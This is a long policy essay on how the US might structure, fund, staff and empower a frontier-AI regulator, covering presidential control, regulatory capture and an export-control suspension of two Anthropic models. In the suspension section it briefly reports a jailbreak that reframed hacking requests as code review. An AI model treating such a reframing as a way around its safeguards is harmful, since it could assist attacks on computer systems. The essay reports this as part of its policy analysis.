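In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member commission with a chair, arguing that a commission deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top of the agency. He also sees a good argument in principle for making it independent of the president, to reduce political pressure, but thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the authority to do so.

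Until June, Congress also had a legal reason to prefer a commission. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but left the protections for commissioners in place. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders under either structure, so the choice depends mainly on how well each would make decisions.

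The FTC's recent history shows how quickly a president can take over a commission. Trump named a sitting member as chair on his first day in office. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats, and he fired the Democrats in March. A commission's main advantage is that members from the other party see the documents, argue before the vote and can publish a dissent. The commission loses that advantage if the president removes those members and leaves their seats empty.

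Hamilton objected to committees because plurality "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and his objection has some force here. If five commissioners approve a model that later causes a disaster, each can blame the others. A commission may also act too slowly on a dangerous model. Rules and certificates take months anyway and would benefit from five opinions, but an emergency order might have to go out overnight. A sensible statute could let the chair alone issue an emergency order that expires after, say, seven days unless the full commission votes to keep it.

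### Where to put it

The main bills would give the job to existing departments, mostly because that is faster. A new body has to find offices, staff and secure computers before it can test anything.

| Host | Relevant expertise | Conflicting missions | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member commission | Has to hire it or take over CAISI | Few, if AI is its only subject | President can dismiss members, though each dismissal is public |
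| New cabinet department | Has to hire it or take over CAISI | Few at first, more if it also promotes AI | One head, who sits in the cabinet |
| Office in Commerce | CAISI's testers and NIST's standards staff | Promotes American business and controls exports | Secretary and White House can both intervene |
| Office in Homeland Security | Cybersecurity staff | Immigration and border enforcement | Secretary has one of the most partisan jobs in government |
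| Office in Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear weapons scientists | Uses and promotes AI for research | Secretary answers to the president, but contractors run most of the laboratories |

The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of an agency with conflicting missions. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict if it regulated AI. Its Secretary is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, and an order suspending an American developer's model might lead foreign customers to switch to a Chinese competitor. The company would complain to the Secretary, and the president probably would too.

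Commerce has also already acted without explaining itself. It placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and Rep. Liccardo's office complained that the government had given no official explanation. A bill requiring the department to give reasons would be an improvement, but Commerce would still hold the same powers.

The Department of Energy has the strongest claim to scientific expertise. Staff at its laboratories know how to handle classified information about weapons, which testers need to check whether a model gives useful help in building one. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the scientists there are generally not federal employees whom the president could fire, though the department can change the contracts. The department also wants AI companies as research partners, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

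Homeland Security is the weakest candidate. Its cybersecurity staff could help after an attack by AI agents, which is roughly the job the AI Kill Switch Act would give the department. But it has no comparable group of experts on frontier models, and immigration would take up most of its Secretary's attention in almost any administration.

A cabinet department would give AI the most prestige and the most direct access to the president, which makes it the worst choice for anyone who accepts Khanna's argument. An executive agency with a single head would cost less to create than a department. Sunstein cites the Environmental Protection Agency as an example.

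A freestanding commission that includes CAISI's staff looks best in the long run, mainly because no other mission would compete with safety. Housing the regulator in the Commerce or Energy department would be quicker. Congress could start there and set a date in the statute for transferring the regulator to the commission. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a weaker version of this approach because it requires only a plan for the later stage.

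### White House review of the agency's rules

The president can also shape an agency's rules without dismissing anyone. Since the 1980s, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has reviewed important rules from the executive departments before they are published. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, extended that review to many independent agencies. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but would presumably apply to an AI commission. It also binds agency employees to the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. If Congress wrote "catastrophic risk" or "adequate" into the law, the White House could decide how the agency interprets those words, at least until a court disagreed.

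Review also takes time. Under the older order that still governs the process, OIRA may spend up to 90 days on a significant proposed rule and up to 90 more on the final version. The FRONTIER Act allows only 180 days for the rules on safety plans, so if OIRA used its full time at both stages, none would be left for writing the rules or reading public comments. OIRA can work faster, and a statutory deadline gives it a reason to, but a White House that disliked the rules could easily delay them.

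The review covers rules, so an order against one company or a certificate for one model would not normally pass through it. White House officials could still telephone the agency about either. Congress could exempt the AI regulator's rules from review, but an agency head whom the president can fire would probably still listen to those officials. Requiring the agency to publish what it sent to the White House and what it received back would be more useful than an exemption. Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, would have his proposed commission consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the White House budget director in certain cases. The same publication rule could cover those consultations, with classified parts removed.

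### What can still limit the president

Suppose that in 2028 a president dislikes the head of one AI developer and wants the agency to suspend the company's model without good reason. He is also friendly with the head of a rival company, whose model did badly in testing, and wants the agency to leave that model alone. A safeguard may prevent the unjustified suspension without stopping him from protecting the rival.

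Fixed terms are the weakest protection on paper, since a president may end one at any time. They still have some effect, because an official appointed by the last president stays by default and the new president has to remove him publicly. Gorsuch observed that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute contains no formal removal protection and that custom kept the agency independent anyway. Such customs have held up poorly since 2025. Congressional Research Service researchers counted dozens of dismissals from protected commissions in Trump's second term before the Court ruled.

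Party balance is more useful if it comes with voting rules. A five-member commission usually has three members from the president's party, who can outvote the other two. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that decisions would need at least one minority vote. If four of five votes were required, the president could not suspend the Example developer's model with only his own party's votes. Firing the two minority members would not help him, because the three who remained would be one vote short.

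A supermajority rule would, however, make it easy for a president to protect a friend. He could fire two members, decline to replace them, and leave the commission unable to order anything. A quorum rule has the same weakness. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board fell to two members and lost the quorum it needs to decide cases. A supermajority rule therefore suits powers that Congress fears a president will abuse, but is dangerous for powers that Congress fears he will neglect. Congress could require four votes to suspend a model for longer than an emergency period, but only a simple majority to demand information or publish a warning.

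Duties with deadlines address neglect. If the statute says that the agency "shall" issue a rule by a certain date, a court can order it to comply. The court can't tell the agency what the rule should contain, and agencies often miss their deadlines for years. The simplest duties work best because anyone can see whether the agency has met them. Sunstein, for example, would require a report on AI risks within 90 days of the commission's creation. Congress could also require the agency to open a case within 30 days of any failed test, which would at least put the rival company's result on record. Somebody would still have to sue if the agency ignored the duty. The Example developer could go to court over an order against it, but a member of the public might struggle to show a right to sue over an order that the agency never issued.

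A duty to give written reasons makes it harder to disguise a grudge. The president's appointee would have to name the danger in the Example developer's model and cite evidence that a judge could check. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Secretary's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census because it found his stated reason contrived. Judges rarely reject an official's reason on that ground, and they usually defer to officials who mention national security. An appointee with competent lawyers could also find something wrong with almost any frontier model. To catch selective enforcement, the statute would also have to require reasons for inaction, including an explanation when the agency treats two models with similar test results differently.

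Court approval before an order takes effect is stronger protection against the suspension, because the president cannot fire a federal judge. Anthropic's draft bill relies on this, as does any proposal that makes the government sue. Court approval can delay action in a real emergency, when hours may matter. It also does not help with the rival, because a judge cannot make the government seek an order. Roberts cited an earlier ruling that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violations of the law.

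Congress may still be able to protect the people who run the tests. The Commerce Secretary could appoint a chief evaluator who signs the test results and has no authority over rules or orders. Congress could let the Secretary dismiss the evaluator only for cause, which would fit the old exception for inferior officers with limited duties, if that exception survives. The staff below the evaluator have civil service protection, but Gorsuch pointed out that presidents can weaken it by reclassifying jobs as policymaking. Congress could state in the law that testing jobs are not policymaking. A president who wanted to suspend the Example developer's model would then have to do so against his own evaluator's findings, and the rival's bad result would exist even if nobody acted on it.

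Another option is to put the testers outside the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, provided that it does not "foist" them on the president. Cases such as *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limit the powers of these agencies. In *Bowsher*, the Court held that Congress could not give the Comptroller General, an official whom only Congress can remove, the power to order budget cuts. A congressional AI office could therefore test models, investigate accidents and publish its findings, but it could not fine developers or order suspensions. It is less clear whether it could force a company to hand over a model. Congress can subpoena evidence, but a standing duty to submit every new model, with penalties, would look like enforcement against a private party.

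Publishing test results can still put pressure on the president, who would find it harder to ignore the rival's failed test once it was public. The Transportation Secretary already has to respond formally to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot issue rules. Congress could require the AI regulator to respond to the testing office in the same way. But the office would depend on Congress, whose support may not last. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and stopped funding it in 1995.

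Sunstein's last suggestion is that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause. Sunstein acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise, and it would not bind the next president. But it would give reporters and members of Congress a clear standard to hold the president to, and might make him hesitate before a firing that he could otherwise present as routine. Trump is unlikely to volunteer the promise, but the Senate would have to confirm commissioners and could refuse to vote on the first nominees until he or his successor made it.

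## Using the AI companies' knowledge, money and staff without giving them control

The president could bend the agency's decisions, and the developers will try to as well. The agency can't keep the developers at a distance, because they have most of what it needs. They hold the models and the training records, and they employ most of the people who know how to build and test such systems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave an example in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older tests checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but a tester has to read every step to see whether it made a bad mistake on the way. For an unreleased model, the record of those steps is usually on the developer's own computers. The companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop working with them, according to the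 same article.

Relying on AI companies' knowledge, money and staff could lead to *regulatory capture*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does and would include even a company's ordinary letter to an agency. A narrower definition is more useful to a drafter, under which an agency is captured when it regularly favors the companies it regulates over the public it should protect. *Law Proofing the Future* also lists conditions that make capture likely, including rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI seems to fit these conditions as well as any industry.

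A company can usually capture its regulator without bribery. Officials who learn a subject from a company's experts tend to see its problems the way the company does, and officials who hope to work there may avoid confronting it. A large company can also overwhelm a small office with technical documents, or persuade Congress to cut its budget. The result may be weak rules, or rules so expensive that only the biggest companies can follow them.

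*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of regulatory capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. It concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It worries more about others whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies, who would all want the regulator to slow AI down. That is a good argument against an agency with power over every use of AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risk, since a bar association has little to gain from a rule on testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

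### What researchers have found

Most of the evidence on capture in AI policy comes from asking people who work in it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their answers are useful for identifying channels of influence, but they are impressions and can't show how often the companies got what they wanted.

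*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in public comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the cited sources and tested its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

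These comments showed no sign of companies overwhelming the agencies with technical evidence, though it should have appeared here if it were happening. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and legal cases more than three times as often as the businesses they represent, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

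Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. But their method would miss the most likely form of it. If OpenAI told an agency how its AI agents behave in training without citing anything, the method would not count the statement, even though it might be what the agency most wanted to know and no university could check it. The researchers also counted what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. The other work they quote on that question is mixed. Susan Yackee and her coauthors found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

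### Comments, committees and technical standards

The comment process has the strongest safeguards of any channel, because comments are normally public and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. But it favors organizations that can pay lawyers and engineers to read a long proposal in about 60 days. The main gap is that an agency has usually made the important choices before it publishes a proposal, often after private meetings that the law on ordinary rulemaking does not prohibit. Congress could require the AI agency to publish a log of its contacts with covered developers from the day it starts drafting, as it could for contacts with the White House.

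An agency that seeks advice from an outside group will probably have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The group needs a charter and a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, though courts have been reluctant to enforce the balance requirement. It must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. Members who serve as individual experts come under federal conflict-of-interest rules, which agencies can waive, but the rules mostly don't cover members who openly represent an industry. Company employees should sit as representatives, so that nobody mistakes their advice for neutral expertise, and they should be a minority.

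The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can overrule its advisory committees. In 2020, no member of an FDA panel voted that the evidence supported Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, but the agency approved it the next year. Three panel members resigned, and the panel's public vote made the approval very hard to defend. Congressional investigators later criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review. An AI agency could use a similar panel for its hardest certification decisions. The White House already has a general advisory panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for a report on AI risks. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, now serves on it.

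*Negotiated rulemaking* gives outsiders more influence. The agency picks a committee of up to about 25 people from the affected groups, and a neutral facilitator helps them try to agree on the text of a proposed rule, which then goes out for public comment. Congress encouraged this in 1990, hoping for faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Law professor Cary Coglianese found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that negotiated rules saved little or no time and were challenged in court at least as often as others. The method would suit a frontier AI regulator badly, because any developer on a committee that works by consensus could delay the text past a short deadline like the FRONTIER Act's.

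Companies probably have the most influence over technical standards. Since 1995, federal law has required agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical instead of writing their own, and an agency can make such a standard binding by referring to it in a rule. These bodies are supposed to be open and balanced and to decide by consensus, but in practice the people who take part are those whose employers pay for months of meetings. Cantwell's framework avoids part of this problem by having NIST write the standards. If the agency uses private standards, Congress should pay for academics and public-interest groups to attend the meetings, and the agency should keep a list of what it changed and why.

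### When the companies write the bill

Companies also try to shape the agency before it exists. Anthropic circulated its draft bill among lawmakers in October 2026, and OpenAI has called for national rules. A company that helps write the statute can influence the agency's later decisions, and no docket records what it asked for.

Nobody should dismiss a draft law because a company wrote it. Charlie Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that he also called it "more than other frontier labs have done". The article says the draft would displace certain state laws and contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which Anthropic is poorly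 placed to judge. Congress can compare a company's draft with competing bills clause by clause and ask the company to defend the differences in public.

The companies' public support for federal testing also needs careful reading. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, as endorsing the bill, which would write the Commerce Department's testing center into law. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The industry may sincerely want competent testers, since a good result from the government reassures customers. But the center's tests are voluntary, so a developer risks much less by supporting them than by supporting an agency that could stop a release.

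Lobbying does not always work. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants federal law to replace state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the association asked him to veto it.

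Opposing groups have also organized. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders to ensure that the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards. Their request rules out developers choosing their own standards but leaves room for industry bodies that work under a regulator.

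### Self-regulatory organizations

A *self-regulatory organization* is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, often with legal backing and under a government agency's supervision. Its members know the industry and pay the organization's costs. AI companies might well prefer one to a federal agency, and several American industries provide examples.

| | FINRA | NERC | INPO |
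|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | North American Electric Reliability Corporation | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
| Covers | Securities brokers | The electricity grid | Nuclear power plants |
| Legal force | Most brokers must join | Grid companies must obey its standards | None |
| Government's role | Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves its standards or sends them back | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the plants separately |
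| Main pressure on members | Fines and expulsion | Fines | Confidential ratings that chief executives and insurers see |

FINRA has the most power over its members and, as a result, the most legal trouble. A private body may help an agency regulate, but the agency has to make the final decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could order a company to withdraw a model would need similar government review.

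The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, began as a voluntary organization. After the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people, investigators found that utilities had broken standards that NERC had no power to enforce. Congress made them enforceable in 2005. Industry members still draft the standards and vote on them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order NERC to produce a standard on a subject but can't write one itself. When a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidelines. Its first mandatory standards on preparing power plants for cold weather took effect in 2023, two years after another freeze in Texas killed more than 200 people. Frontier AI changes much faster than power plants, so a regulator that had to wait for developers to vote would often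 act too late.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most hopeful precedent for AI. Nuclear companies set it up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realized that one more bad accident anywhere could close all their plants. Its inspectors visit each plant every couple of years and give it a rating, which the chief executives see and the industry's insurer takes into account. Because the reports stay confidential, the companies tell INPO things they might hide from the government. AI developers probably learned from the Hugging Face breach that they too depend on one another's conduct.

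The comparison is limited because nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and could share their mistakes without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which kept inspectors in the plants and could close them. Without a regulator like that, confidential ratings would mostly protect the developers from embarrassment. Congress could let the developers form such a body to share information on incidents and safety methods, with protection from antitrust suits, if they also reported serious incidents to the agency.

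### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a different way of using private expertise. They introduced it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would set and enforce the detailed technical requirements. The government would check the results and could withdraw a regulator's license.

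In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, a government could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit, and private regulators would work out how banks should reach it. In ordinary performance-based regulation, the banks would choose the method. Private regulators could also raise capital, match AI companies' salaries and change their requirements quickly, while the government would only need enough experts to set targets and check whether they are met.

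The scheme's weak point is its target, because the government can't count catastrophes that haven't happened the way a bank regulator can count loans every quarter. It would have to use substitutes such as failed tests and near misses, and two private regulators with the same good record might differ greatly in how well they prevent disaster. Choosing the right substitutes requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

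Competition could also favor the regulator that asks least of its customers. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators copy whatever strategies pay best. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior works badly, because companies adjust to how closely they are watched and the regulators then lose their reason to improve. Paying regulators routinely, but withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught, works better. But the model assumes a government strong enough to force every company to use a regulator. A government captured by the industry would not be strong enough, so the scheme still needs a sound public agency.

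*Both eyes open* also asks whether private regulators could survive as businesses, or whether AI companies would buy them. There are only about five very large developers, so a regulator might have just two customers and would lose half its income if one left. Congress could reduce these risks by having the agency assign regulators to companies and by banning takeovers. The FRONTIER Act takes a more modest approach, in which licensed evaluators assess developers but do not write the rules.

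### Who should pay for the agency

The federal center that tests AI models now gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills and most of the debate still refer to CAISI. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, offices and equipment, $10 million pays for about 33 people. Congress could raise the amount, but it would have to renew the increase every year, and it might cut the agency's budget if the agency annoyed powerful companies.

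The alternative is to charge the developers. Sunstein suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund his commission, but adds, "This is not clear." He gives no reasons, though other agencies' experience explains the doubt.

Congress introduced drug-review fees in 1992 because the FDA was slow and short of staff. A company pays a fee when it applies for approval and a yearly fee for each approved product. In fiscal 2026, the application fee is about $4.7 million if clinical data are required. In recent years, these and similar fees have covered roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and a little under half of its whole budget. Congress must renew the program every five years, and the current one expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including review deadlines. These negotiations are probably a bigger danger to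 the FDA's independence than the money. If Congress doesn't renew the program in time, the agency may have to lay off reviewers, so both the FDA and Congress are under pressure to accept a deal the industry likes.

The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, and that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had risen slightly. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000, a net gain for patients. A dangerous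 AI model could harm people who never chose to use it, so a hurried approval might do far more harm than it does with drugs. An AI agency could charge fees without promising deadlines in return.

The NRC depends even more on fees from the companies it regulates, which cover about 85 percent of its budget. It bills applicants a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on their cases and charges each operating reactor about $5 million a year. Hourly billing makes slow reviews expensive, which annoys the industry, and in 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to cap the hourly fees it collects to enforce deadlines. Researchers have studied the effect of fees on safety much less for nuclear power than for drugs. A fixed annual charge looks better for AI, because the agency would receive the same amount whether it approved a model, rejected it or took another six months.

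Suppose the AI agency has 300 employees at $300,000 each. It would cost $90 million a year, close to the $100 million for CAISI in the June discussion draft. Suppose also that five developers share this cost and have a combined revenue of $200 billion, including $8 billion for the Example developer and $100 billion for the largest.

| How the fee is split | Example developer pays | Largest developer pays |
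|---|---|---|
| Equally | $18 million | $18 million |
| By revenue | $3.6 million | $45 million |
| By revenue, with a cap of 30 percent of the total | About $5 million | $27 million |

All of these are small sums for the companies. An equal fee would take about 0.2 percent of the Example developer's revenue and less than 0.02 percent of the largest developer's, so it favors the leader a little. A fee based on revenue is fairer, but half the agency's money would then come from one company, and a merger or a bad year at that company would disrupt the budget. The cap is a reasonable compromise. The figures leave out the computers needed for testing. Renting 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each would add about $17.5 million.

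The statute should fix the fee formula, so that the agency never has to bargain with the companies over its income. Whether the agency may spend the fees without a yearly vote in Congress is a harder question. Removing the yearly vote would protect the agency from lobbyists who go after its budget. But since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can control the agency's leaders, and without that vote Congress could not easily cut off the agency's money if a president abused the agency. Congress could approve the fees for three years at a time and let the previous year's amount continue if it missed the deadline, which would prevent the kind of sudden funding loss that the drug program faces.

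### Finding and keeping the staff

The agency will need more than funding to hire staff, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Congress has exempted some financial regulators from the scale, and the June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above it. The FRONTIER Act dropped that authority along with the $100 million. It authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office, and its fees would cover little more than the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements. Critics are right that the bill barely creates the office, since the new official would have to start writing the rules with no staff.

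The Commerce Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which is unusual for that rank. A confirmation hearing is one of the few occasions when the public learns what an official owns and where they used to work, so the bill gives up an easy protection against capture.

CAISI's recent history suggests that better pay would not be enough to attract and keep good researchers. Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later. The center stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Good researchers can earn more elsewhere, and many would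 join the government mainly to do important work they could publish. A statutory right to publish test results, with classified parts removed, might attract more of them than another $50,000 a year.

Many of the regulator's best job candidates will come from AI companies, and many will later go back. Evidence on whether such moves make regulators more lenient is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference may be that lawyers impress future employers by winning cases, while examiners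 can please them by granting patents. Staff who approve AI models are more like the patent examiners, so they should probably face a longer ban on joining a developer whose model they reviewed.

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled. Those rules fit a large industry better than one with five leading firms. Suppose a safety researcher leaves an AI developer for the agency and keeps her shares. She would have to sell them before working on almost anything, because even an order against a rival could raise their value. Officials who must sell can usually postpone the capital gains tax, but shares in a private company may have no buyer. Congress could let her transfer the shares to an independent trustee who must sell them within a fixed time, and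 bar her from decisions about individual companies until they are sold.

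## Choosing the agency's powers, from disclosure to shutdown

The federal government already has several ways to put pressure on AI developers, though Congress designed none of them for frontier models. Voluntary commitments are the weakest. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, and the accord that Trump signed in September 2026 also relies on promises. These carry a little legal weight because the FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but a company can avoid that risk by promising very little.

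Private lawsuits can cost a developer far more. If an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers and patients died, their families could sue the developer for negligence. The case might take years, since the developer would probably blame the customer who gave the agent its instructions. Damages also add no further deterrence once the harm exceeds what the company could pay. The Example developer, with $8 billion in revenue, might survive a $1 billion judgment, but a $50 billion judgment would bankrupt it. It therefore has no financial reason to take more care to avoid a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

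The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders and collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to require reports on the largest models, but the Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed to carry this out. The act mainly helps the government get products and information from companies. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use. The act's power to allocate scarce materials might conceivably support a restriction on a model, but a model is not scarce the way steel was during the Korean War.

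Export controls have proved much stronger. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In June 2026 the government used these powers to take two AI models offline.

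### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in the second week of June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Fable 5's safeguards blocked many requests related to hacking, and Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that cited national security authorities and ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had only orally described a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix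 its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A developer can't easily check each user's nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that customers had also built such models into internal tools and agents that send requests automatically, so a foreign employee might reach a controlled model without knowing it. The same article calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) described the controls as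 the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI.

By 1 July, 19 days after the letter, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government still had not told the company why it had imposed them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a real weakness, officials changed their minds, or the two sides made a deal. Most of what the public knows about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make it look weak. Officials may have had classified evidence they could not share.

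The episode shows that the federal government can stop a frontier model within hours, without a new agency. It also shows that export controls are poorly suited to the task, because they regulate who receives a technology, not whether it is safe. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to all Americans, including criminals. The government should have had to explain why the model was too dangerous for a Canadian engineer in Seattle but not for them.

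A company also has little recourse against an export control. The 2018 law exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies ask a court to set aside an arbitrary order. Anthropic could have claimed a violation of its constitutional rights or asked the department to reconsider, but it had no ordinary way to have a court require the evidence.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for a recall. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The argument serves the company's interests, but it is probably right. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

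### Reports and inspections

The mildest power a statute can grant is to make companies disclose what they know. Under the FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. A developer may not knowingly create a false impression in that report. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Under Secretary must also set up a confidential channel for incident reports from any member of the public, including the developer's employees.

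*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI, and questions whether the government is ready for the stricter ones. It favors incident reporting as an early step. This is sound advice, since officials can't write good rules without knowing what has gone wrong, but disclosure works only if someone can check the information disclosed.

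The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator weak investigative powers. The Under Secretary may read audit reports and order an extra assessment of a very large developer by a licensed evaluator, but the bill does not let the office inspect a laboratory, subpoena records or run a model itself. The Example developer falls below the top tier, so officials would learn of its weaknesses mainly from the company and the auditor it pays. An adequate statute would let the agency demand documents, interview employees and test a model before and after release.

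The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further by letting the Energy Department demand model weights. But a government computer holding the weights of every leading model would be a major target for spies. Officials could instead run most tests on the developer's premises, and the FRONTIER Act already lets developers require auditors to do their testing there.

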